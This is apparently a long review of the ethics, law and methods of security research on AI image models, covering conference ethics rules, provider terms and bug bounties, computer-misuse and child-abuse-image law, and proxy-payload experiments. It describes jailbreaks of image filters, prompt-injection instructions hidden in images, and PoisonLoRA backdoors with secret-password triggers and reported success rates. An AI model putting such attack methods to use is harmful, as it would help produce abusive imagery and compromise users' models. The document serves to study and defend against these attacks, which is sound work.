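In its 2027 call for papers, USENIX strongly encourages authors to include an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or serious risks. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection. USENIX also refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, which say that precedent is not a sufficient justification. These positions are compatible if authors who use an established method can keep their explanation short but must still think through the ethics of their own study.

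The 2027 rules also change the artifact exception. Where possible, authors should now give reviewers even the artifacts they will never publish, and reviewers must keep them confidential. Reviewers can then check that an attack works without anyone releasing it. "Adversarial risk" is now an acceptable reason for keeping an artifact private, with no mention of waiting for defences. This fits open-weight models better, but it also makes it easier to withhold an artifact indefinitely.

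The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the third of the four leading conferences, requires authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper, though they can write "None". They must report any flaws by the deadline for replying to reviewers unless the organisers grant an exception. Authors who develop a new kind of attack should discuss how people could use it for harm. Those who test live systems should consider whether they might waste the provider's staff time or upset and confuse its users. The conference strongly encourages authors to share code and data but does not require it for acceptance.

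| Conference | Ethics statement | Reporting flaws | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | On discovery, unless there is a convincing reason to wait | Required at submission, with exceptions that reviewers must accept |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises concerns | Follows the USENIX 2026 policy | Shared with reviewers, or an explanation; redacted versions encouraged |
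| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required, but may be "None" | By the deadline for replying to reviewers | Strongly encouraged |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | Public, or an explanation; reviewers see private artifacts where possible |

The fourth conference, NDSS, also has an ethics committee. Its 2024 call for papers included guidance on reporting flaws and considering who might be harmed. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gives authors a checklist. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of how the four conferences handle ethics, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report that several researchers have suggested that security conferences copy the checklist.

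When USENIX introduced the compulsory appendix for 2025, more than 20% of first-round papers failed, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. A former conference chair said of the appendix that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", in an interview with Hantke and colleagues. Hantke and colleagues still recommend that conferences keep the sections compulsory, with a few short questions that let researchers certify that low-risk work needs no further discussion. Huiyun Peng, a co-author of the stakeholder guide, said in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* that ethical standards should be "scaffolds" for research and should not prevent the study of attacks.

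### What researchers wrote before they had to

Most papers did not discuss ethics when doing so was optional. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Two or more people coded each of the first 460, and one person coded each of the rest, with a spot check of 10% of the total. Of the 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, 270 had a dedicated ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

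Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about one in five of the rest. Research on attacks against image tools often involves no human subjects, even though the attacks can affect people who never took part in the research. The most common ethical topic was the balance of risks and benefits, but only 159 papers (14%) discussed it. Reporting flaws to vendors came up in 257 papers.

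Hantke and colleagues searched the papers of the same four conferences for phrases such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". In 2024, 22.3% of the papers contained such phrases, with the lowest share at CCS (16.5%) and the highest at USENIX (28.3%). A count made by reading the papers had given 27.3% for the same conferences and year, so the method alone can change the result by about five percentage points. The search covered 2000 to 2024 and found almost no such phrases before the late 2000s. It left out 2025 because USENIX's requirement would have inflated that year's figure.

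An earlier study, *Ethics of Computer Security and Privacy Research* (2023), identified ethical concerns in 963 of 3,756 papers (about 26%) from three leading conferences between 2010 and 2022. This share is close to the other figures but measures something different, because a paper can raise an ethical concern without its authors discussing it.

### What researchers say they do

The 24 security researchers interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* often relied on instinct and experience when making ethical decisions, and several had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. One complained about colleagues who insist that ethics is clear-cut, yet think it unethical to attack an American company's firewall and ethical to breach China's national one.

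Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a conference, and ten junior ones. More than half of the 20 said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. Two junior researchers admitted to copying the section from other papers or having a language model write it. The sample is small, and the volunteers were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues, so the numbers don't show how common either experience is.

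They also described how ethics committees work. After a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission website. The committee can only make a recommendation to the conference chairs, who decide. Sometimes the chairs publish the paper with a statement about the ethical concerns.

An ethics committee may never see a harmful study if reviewers concentrate on the technical work and don't flag it. Even when they flag it, the research is already finished. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought there were too few people to staff such a service. One had already closed for lack of interest. Standards also vary between conferences. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

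### Why ethics statements are weak evidence of conduct

A missing statement is not evidence of careless research. Most of the 839 papers without one contained theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, not reports of specific vulnerabilities or studies of people. Among the rest, some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them. A statement may be copied, and even an original one contains only what the authors chose to disclose. One experienced reviewer said of authors, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up", but did not think anyone could determine from a paper whether the research itself was ethical.

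Counts of published papers also omit studies that researchers abandoned or conferences rejected on ethical grounds, which are the clearest cases of ethics changing the outcome. They cannot measure the effect of making ethics statements compulsory either, because the share of papers with a statement would rise to 100% whether or not researchers behaved differently.

The counts measure what researchers thought they had to report, which in 2024 was mostly approval for research on people and the disclosure of flaws. The surveys covered only security conferences, not computer-vision conferences such as CVPR and ICCV, where many attacks on image models are published.

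If authors follow USENIX's rule and name the company they told and its response, the company can confirm or deny their account. Outsiders can't check an author's claim that the benefits outweighed the harms in the same way, because it is a judgement they can only agree or disagree with.

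## What law and terms of service allow testers to do

USENIX may accept a paper based on tests that broke a provider's terms, but its decision doesn't bind the provider or prosecutors. The provider can close the researchers' accounts during the study or sue them for breach of contract. Prosecutors can bring charges if the tests broke a computer-misuse law or produced images that are illegal to make.

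Most of these risks arise on hosted services. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to lose and doesn't access anyone else's system, though the model's licence and the laws on illegal images still apply.

### What the providers forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, as they stood in November 2025. The terms varied widely in how strict and specific they were, and they complicated security research in particular. OpenAI and xAI have since revised their rules.

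OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Read literally, the first phrase would cover even a researcher who only counts how often plain requests produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners case by case, and may require a written agreement.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", collect output automatically, or let anyone else use their account, so testers can't share a login. The terms do not limit a person to one account, and a tester who opens several breaks no express rule unless the extra accounts are used to get around a usage limit. Business customers have separate terms, as do users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, so members of an international team may have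 agreed to different contracts.

Google's general terms forbid jailbreaking except as part of its own safety and bug-testing programmes, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service. On a help page about Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company lists "attempts to circumvent safety protections" among the signs of misuse that its software and staff look for. In October 2025, business customers of Google Cloud also could not test the services "in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless their agreement expressly allowed it.

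Midjourney has the strictest account rules. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) limit each person to one account, forbid automated tools, and let the company end access "at any time, and for any reason". A researcher who needed 5,000 pictures would have to type every prompt by hand from a single account. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* also forbid account sharing and any attempt to create adult content or gore, even if it fails. An input may be forbidden even if the filter does not block it, so a tester cannot argue that the filter allowed the prompt. Neither document contains an exception for research.

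xAI, which makes the chatbot and image tool Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". It also bans stripping watermarks and records of origin from pictures, which rules out some tests of the protections that companies add to their output. People may get round its safeguards only if they belong to an official red team, a group that a company authorises to attack its own systems, or have "official written consent". xAI used to ask only for its "official blessing", so an informal go-ahead from an employee may no longer be enough.

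SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit users from sharing accounts or returning after the company has removed them. They don't apply to Grok inside the social network X, which has its own terms, so the same prompt can fall under different contracts depending on where the tester types it. An older version of the business terms, xAI's *Terms of Service*, banned tools that "benchmark" the company's services, which would have ruled out ordinary performance comparisons.

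### Whether bug bounties cover image jailbreaks

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws and usually permits them to test certain systems. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have one, but none of these programmes clearly covers image jailbreaks.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that undresses the person in an uploaded photograph would probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because OpenAI usually responds to image jailbreaks by retraining a filter or revising a policy.

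OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in biology. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the top reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats the company's whole biosafety challenge. Anthropic also invites reports of universal jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. A jailbreak bounty is therefore workable if the company sets the target and the test in advance. An image bounty would need a fixed set of forbidden pictures and a judge that both sides accept. Agreeing on these would be difficult because people often disagree about what breaks the rules.

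Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025 with a top base reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks people to report through the feedback tools in each product. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google's terms permit jailbreaking only within its testing programmes, so the public AI bounty doesn't give testers a permitted way to do it.

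In a February 2026 copy of its reporting instructions, xAI asked people to email jailbreaks to its safety team and to send product security bugs to HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms. Providing an email address for jailbreak reports doesn't authorise the tests that produce them.

| Provider | Who may get round the safeguards | Where a jailbreak report goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partners with a case-by-case exception | A feedback form, or a private bounty for some harms |
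| Google | People in its testing programmes | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Midjourney | No stated exception | Users can flag individual images for moderators |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Its official red team, or anyone with written consent | The safety team's mailbox, as of February 2026 |

Researcher-access programmes give clearer permission to fewer people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a one-off OpenAI scheme from December 2024, in which safety researchers could apply to test new models before release. OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI selects the members and commissions their work, which may take some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. These arrangements protect the testers, but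 OpenAI chooses who tests its products and often what they look for.

OpenAI's bounty rules may also protect some uninvited testers. In a copy from July 2024, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but promised safe harbour for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. OpenAI also said the bounty policy would override any conflicting agreements. The 2026 safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek.

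If OpenAI has kept both clauses, a researcher could argue that they override the ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI could reply that jailbreaks are out of scope and that its rules authorise only in-scope tests. To be protected, testers also had to use only their own accounts and keep the details confidential until OpenAI agreed to their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

### Midjourney's suspension of Reid Southen

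In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, tested whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted characters and film stills. Midjourney banned him after he posted near copies on social media. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published the tests in IEEE Spectrum. They showed that even short prompts naming no film or character could produce recognisable characters and film scenes. They also reported that Southen had opened two more accounts to finish the work, and that Midjourney had closed both and kept the subscription fees.

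Southen believed the company had singled him out for criticising it, since other people were posting similar pictures. He said this in Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, and added that Midjourney had changed its terms within 48 hours of his report. The clause that he and Marcus quoted is still in the terms. Users may not "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", and those who do risk a permanent ban or legal action. The word "try" is a problem for testers, because they check whether a tool copies protected characters by trying to make it do so.

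Only Midjourney knows why it banned him. His second and third accounts would breach today's terms whatever he used them for, so a similar ban now would be weak evidence of retaliation. At other companies too, outsiders often can't tell whether a user was punished for testing or for breaching the terms. Of ten leading AI developers in Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users some justification when they enforced them.

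Southen still published after his ban, and he was testing a serious question, as Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. A single case can't show how often providers suspend testers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that even the implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research. If they are right, counting bans would understate the problem, because the count would miss people who never start a test.

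### US computer-misuse law

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the police database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who types a forbidden prompt into an image service is misusing access they already have, which is a breach of contract but probably not a crime.

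A tester is in a weaker legal position after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop and tried to block it. The court said breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Facebook had clearly withdrawn its permission. A provider could make the same argument against a tester who opens a new account to finish a study after an explicit ban.

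In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The department's definition, which HackerOne also uses, covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system safer.

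It is unclear whether a broken nudity filter counts as a security flaw. A poisoned add-on file probably does, because it makes someone else's model behave in a way its user did not choose. A prompt that gets a nude picture out of a hosted service doesn't expose anyone's data or damage a system, so a prosecutor could call it a breach of content rules. HackerOne asked the department to explain how its policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

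The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. States have their own computer-misuse laws. Companies can bring civil claims under the federal Act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating an incident can count towards that sum. A large test that sets off alerts and occupies a provider's security staff for several days could plausibly cause a loss of that size.

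### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It is doubtful that this ban covers jailbreaks, because a safety filter controls which pictures a user receives. The provider would have to argue that the filter also controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the model's code.

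The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and an existing one protects security research. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another exemption to cover research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. It would have protected studies that do not look for security flaws in the usual sense, including many tests of image filters.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as closed accounts, came from the providers' control over their platforms and not from section 1201. The refusal therefore did not make image jailbreaks illegal, and an exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen. HackerOne still cites recommendations for such an exemption among the grounds for its safe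 harbour. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

An exemption would protect only the act of bypassing a measure. Another part of section 1201 bans distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose, so researchers who can lawfully carry out an attack may still be unable to publish its code. Section 1202 bans people from removing information about a work's author or owner if they know, or should know, that this will help someone infringe copyright. Testers who strip watermarks can reduce the risk of violating section 1202 by using pictures they made themselves.

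### Illegal images

None of these protections helps a tester who produces sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess such images. The definition includes computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from those of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Another federal law covers obscene pictures of children even if the children do not exist. Neither law has an exception for safety research. Prosecutors must prove that defendants knew what they were doing, but not that they meant any harm.

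One narrow defence lets a person charged with possession avoid conviction if they had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and showed them to nobody else. It helps someone who finds an image by accident but does not cover producing one. A tester who deliberately prompts a service for such an image could also face a charge of attempt, even if the filter blocks the request.

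The provider may alert the authorities itself. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI and SpaceXSI tell users that they make these reports. A company could forgive a tester for breaking its terms, but it can't waive the duty to report or promise that nobody will prosecute.

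US courts have protected some wholly artificial images under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making obscene pictures of children with Stable Diffusion, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. But the judge let the charges for producing and sending the pictures stand, and the government appealed. An image generator may also produce a picture that looks like a real child whatever the prompt asks for. Researchers would therefore be unwise to plan a study around this ruling, and they use a proxy payload instead.

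In Britain it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a "pseudo-photograph" that appears to be one. Having a "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one. Developers and child-protection groups therefore had no clear way to check directly, before a model's release, whether it could produce these images.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed to change this through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could then designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers. The government gave the example of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The tests would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The announcement did not authorise anybody. The scheme protects only testers whom ministers have designated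 under legislation in force, so an academic without a designation is in the same position as before, however careful the study.

British law now makes it an offence to create a sexual fake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In the US, the Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images. Testers can avoid making these fakes by testing nudity filters with generated faces, or with photographs of adults who have agreed to this particular use.

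### Proposals for a safe harbour

Since the obstacles come mostly from the providers, several researchers have asked the providers to remove them. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows an agreed disclosure policy. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a provider's monitoring software receives the same prompts from researchers and abusers. Longpre and colleagues suggested two solutions. An independent body, such as a university, could check researchers in advance and vouch for them. Or a company could suspend accounts as usual but offer an appeal in which researchers could show what they were doing and the company would have to explain its decision. Prior checks suit planned studies, while appeals also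 help people like Southen who come across a problem and keep testing.

A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. In another 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to every company affected.

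HackerOne (2026) made the most concrete attempt so far to protect researchers when it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. The framework covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which removes doubt about whether a jailbreak counts as security research. HackerOne also thinks a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards.

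| Risk to a tester | Justice Department policy (2022) | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The provider closes the account | No help | Limited exemptions from its terms |
| The provider sues | No help | Promises not to |
| Federal computer-misuse charge | Tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research | Treats the research as authorised, which would help the defence |
| Somebody else sues | No help | Promises support |
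| Charge for producing illegal images | No help | No help |

Adoption is voluntary. In its announcement, HackerOne listed well-known customers, including Anthropic and General Motors, but did not name any that had adopted the framework. Researchers can identify adopters by a badge on their programme pages. The framework is available only to HackerOne's customers. OpenAI's bounty is on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, and Google has its own, so neither can adopt it simply by changing a setting, but both could make the same promises in their own terms.

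HackerOne's framework also leaves gaps for companies that do adopt it. It does not change which systems a programme covers, and it applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls. If a small company builds a photo editor on another firm's image model, the small company's promise would not bind that firm. The people whose photographs a tester uploads also keep their own legal rights.

The companies have reasons for caution. OpenAI wrote in its bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That is a good reason not to pay for each jailbreak but a weak reason to refuse protection to people who report them, and OpenAI itself offered protection without payment in 2024. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but wants to coordinate the date so that publication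 doesn't harm its customers.

A broad promise could also attract abusers who call themselves researchers when a provider catches them. The Justice Department addressed the same problem in 2022 by looking at conduct, so someone who finds a flaw to extort its owner gets no protection. Image providers could apply a similar standard, asking whether the person used generated faces, kept the pictures private and reported the flaw promptly. But they could check most of this only after the test, when their software may already have closed the account, so researchers would still need an effective way to appeal.

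## Laboratory experiments with harmless payloads

Researchers can demonstrate an attack without making the harmful picture by using a harmless one instead. They must do this for sexual images of children, which are illegal to make. They could sometimes use the real payload for gore, nudity or fake pictures of real people, but a substitute spares the people in the pictures and those who have to check them.

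A poisoned file that makes a model generate a harmless image, such as a teapot, can't test a nudity filter, but it can test safeguards that ignore what the image shows. For example, if a site that hosts add-on files checks only whether a new file is a copy of an old one, a poisoned file that produces a teapot tests that check as well as one that produces a nude.

### Banned dogs and stolen calendars

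Researchers can test attacks on content filters harmlessly by building a filter that bans something innocent and then trying to get past it. *SneakyPrompt*, a 2023 paper on automated attacks against image filters, includes tests of this kind with prompts about dogs and cats. The attack still has to defeat a real filter, but nobody has to look at unpleasant images.

Beating a dog filter shows that an attack can find gaps in a filter, but the success rate is a poor predictor of how well the attack would work against a nudity filter. This is because people agree much less about what counts as nudity than about what counts as a dog, as Kharlapenko and colleagues found when their own team labelled images.

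Testers can also carry out a real attack on their own accounts. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures that became readable only when an AI system shrank the pictures. To show that such an attack can steal private data, testers can put invented appointments in their own calendar and have the system send them to their own email address. This demonstrates the whole theft without exposing real data. The method works badly for attacks that produce disturbing pictures, because a gory image is just as disturbing on the tester's own account.

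### A child wearing glasses

Image models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to produce abuse images without having seen any. The child-safety group Thorn and others therefore recommend removing images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations.

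In December 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, tested whether removing images of children from a model's training data prevents people from using it to make such material. The researchers could not try to make the forbidden images, so they tried to make pictures of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

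The team first needed a way to identify images of children, so it compared more than 20 automatic methods on images that people had already labelled. The best method combined a model that analyses images with a long list of words for children. On one set of 10,000 labelled images, it found 93.9% of those with a child but also flagged 35% of those without one.

Creţu and colleagues used this method to filter two public collections of captioned pictures, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million pictures containing human faces). The filter removed roughly a quarter of each, but they estimated that it still missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. They then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, keeping everything else the same so that they could attribute any difference to the filter.

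They compared four ways of attacking the filtered models:

- ordinary prompts built from a template
- prompts that a language model kept rewording after seeing how earlier ones had done
- further training of the model on pictures of children
- further training on photographs of one particular child, to reproduce that child's likeness

Anyone who can type a prompt can try the first two. The others usually require a copy of the model, so they are mainly a danger with open-weight models.

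People judged the results. The team recruited 1,135 raters online, who scored how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 to 3. A score of 1 or more counted as a success for the attacker. From the average success rate *r*, the team calculated how many pictures an attacker would have to make for a 95% chance of at least one success. This is the smallest *n* for which

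1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With ordinary prompts, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 pictures, which means that between 22% and 24% of its pictures succeeded.

| Model and attack | Pictures needed (CC3M) | Pictures needed (LAION-Face) | Average age raters saw (CC3M) | Average age raters saw (LAION-Face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, reworded prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
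| Filtered, then trained on pictures of children | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Unfiltered, ordinary prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |

With ordinary prompts, the filter lowered raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale and made the children they did see look more than seven years older. But a dozen attempts take very little time, and further training undid most of the protection. When the team trained models to reproduce a particular child, it found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

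The filter also damaged innocent uses. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in that collection showed children. When the team asked for a "mother", both filtered models drew noticeably older women.

### How well glasses stand in for abuse

Creţu and colleagues also state their conclusion more strongly, writing that filtering "does not prevent" image models from producing abuse images, although none of their models produced one. Extending their result from glasses to abuse images assumes that a model can combine a child with sexual content about as easily as with glasses.

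They caution that pictures of people in glasses show faces but often not bodies, so the experiment could not cover poses. Real abuse images may not show a face. The team also doesn't know which pictures an abuser would find good enough, and suggests asking police officers who work on such cases.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of substitute can matter. To imitate a perfect filter, they used an older version of Stable Diffusion and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character. After further training on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, the model could draw the character, even wearing glasses.

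The name contains the Spanish word for a kitten, which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the training with the letters of the name scrambled. The model could then reliably draw the character in a forest but not in glasses. The character wore glasses in at least 85 of 100 pictures only after the team also retrained the part of the model that processes the prompt. If the team had chosen "in a forest" as its test instead of "wearing glasses", it would have recorded a success before this retraining.

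This problem weakens the main result less than it might seem to. The filter was meant to stop the model from drawing children, and the experiment tested that directly, since the glasses replaced only content that the filter was never meant to remove. A model that draws a recognisable child within a dozen attempts has not lost the ability. Failed attacks would have been much harder to interpret, because a model that can't put glasses on a child might still produce something harmful. Creţu and colleagues similarly argue that although needing only a few attempts shows that a defence is weak, needing many would not prove it strong, because abusers may be willing to wait days for a result.

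### Invented people in place of real ones

The study used glasses as a harmless payload, but one part of it still involved real children. To test whether a model could learn a particular child's likeness, Creţu and colleagues collected eight photographs of each of three child actors from their public social media profiles. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and wrote that ideally they would have asked the child and a parent for consent.

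Other researchers avoid the problem by generating pictures of fictitious people. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that slightly alters a photograph before its owner posts it, so that AI editors have trouble reusing its contents. To test the program, the researchers needed examples of the abuse it should prevent, including edits that put someone in a compromising situation or cover them in blood. They generated every source picture with a Google image model.

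Their test set has 300 cases, divided equally among harmless edits, defamation and graphic violence. Half the cases in each group change something within the original scene, and half move the subject to a new one. The team generated more than 1,000 candidates. Two authors reviewed each one and kept only those they both approved. In the defamation cases, the face had to be distinctive enough for a judge to tell whether the edited picture still showed the same person.

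Unlike the glasses, this substitution leaves out only the victim. The edited pictures are gory or defamatory, so the test covers the harmful edit itself. On FLUX.2, an open-weight editor, 81% of the edits succeeded on unprotected pictures and 3.3% on protected ones.

Because an editor may handle AI-made pictures differently from photographs, Grebe and colleagues also tested 40 photographic examples from another test set. Without protection, 30 of the 40 edits succeeded, and with protection only one did. This suggests that the protection also works on photographs, though the sample was small and did not include defamation or gore. The team avoided harmful edits of real people on ethical grounds, so the protection remains untested against the edits that matter most to victims.

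Invented people are probably a better stand-in for private individuals than for celebrities. An image editor that wasn't trained on pictures of someone has to take their face from the photograph, which is the step the program disrupts. But its training data may include pictures of a film star, and a prompt with the star's name could then produce the face without the photograph.

### One attack with four payloads

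Using harmless and harmful payloads in the same study tests substitution more directly. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with PoisonLoRA, an attack that poisons the add-on files people share for image models. The four payloads were a Nike logo, a link to a phishing site that did not exist, gore, and sexual images.

The team compared PoisonLoRA with earlier attacks and tried it on several popular add-on files. Two of these files, "Artem" and "line", received all four payloads.

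| Payload | What sets it off | Success in the comparison with earlier attacks | Success on "Artem" | Success on "line" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand logo | An ordinary word | 97.2% | 96.4% | 91.2% |
| Phishing link | An ordinary word | 89.4% | 97.8% | 86.4% |
| Gore | A secret password | 95.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Sexual content | A secret password | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

All of these rates are high, which suggests that harmless payloads can reveal the mechanism. A small file can hide behaviour that its users don't know about, whether the resulting images show a logo or blood. The logo alone would also have been enough to rank the attacks, because PoisonLoRA came out far ahead with every payload. None of the earlier attacks exceeded 7.4% with the logo or 2% with any other payload.

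The rates are not a clean comparison of payloads because the team used a different method for each pair. For the logo and the phishing link, it trained the file on doctored example pictures. For gore and sexual content, it edited the file's internal numbers directly, without pictures. The triggers also differed. An ordinary word such as "sportswear" set off the logo, so unsuspecting users would produce it, while only someone who knew the password could produce the gore.

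These differences can change the results greatly. On "line", success with gore fell from 98.0% to 28.4% when the prompt also included the word that turns on the file's advertised style, while success with the harmless logo stayed at about 91%. A test with only the logo would have suggested that the extra word hardly mattered, and these figures don't show whether the payload or the method made the difference. The logo also gave a misleading idea of the effort involved, since in one measurement the logo file took about 25 minutes to make and the gore file took 17 seconds.

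The measurements were also more reliable for some payloads than for others. Even without an add-on file, the underlying model drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of pictures when the prompt mentioned sportswear, so some of the logos counted as successes may not have been caused by the attack. The other payloads did not appear in the unpoisoned tests. The automatic judges detected about 86% of the sexual images in a set that people had labelled, compared with 96% to 99% for the other payloads. People rechecked the pictures that the judges had rejected, which should have corrected most of these errors.

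Small differences between images can change an attack's success rate. In a study of models that read pictures, Chen and colleagues, a separate team, tested two versions of an attack image that differed in padding and borders, and their success rates were 19 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst payloads in the PoisonLoRA comparison is smaller, at about 10 points. Chen and colleagues credited a change in success to one property of an image only if no other property they measured had changed. A fair test of payloads would likewise keep the add-on file, method, trigger, prompts and judge the same and change only the payload, for instance by hiding the logo behind a password with the method used for gore.

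The choice of payload also affects defences, because a detector trained only on logos may miss files that carry a more harmful payload. Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a program that checks the numbers inside an add-on file for signs of poisoning. At best, it classified 84% of files correctly when it had been trained on the payload and 78% when the payload was new. In another configuration, its accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

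Harmless payloads made it possible to run tests on live model-sharing sites. Chen and colleagues uploaded only the logo and phishing files, because the sites' rules forbid sexual content and gore. The uploads therefore could not show whether the sites' image checks would have stopped sexual or gory images.

### Whether people ignore a harmless demonstration

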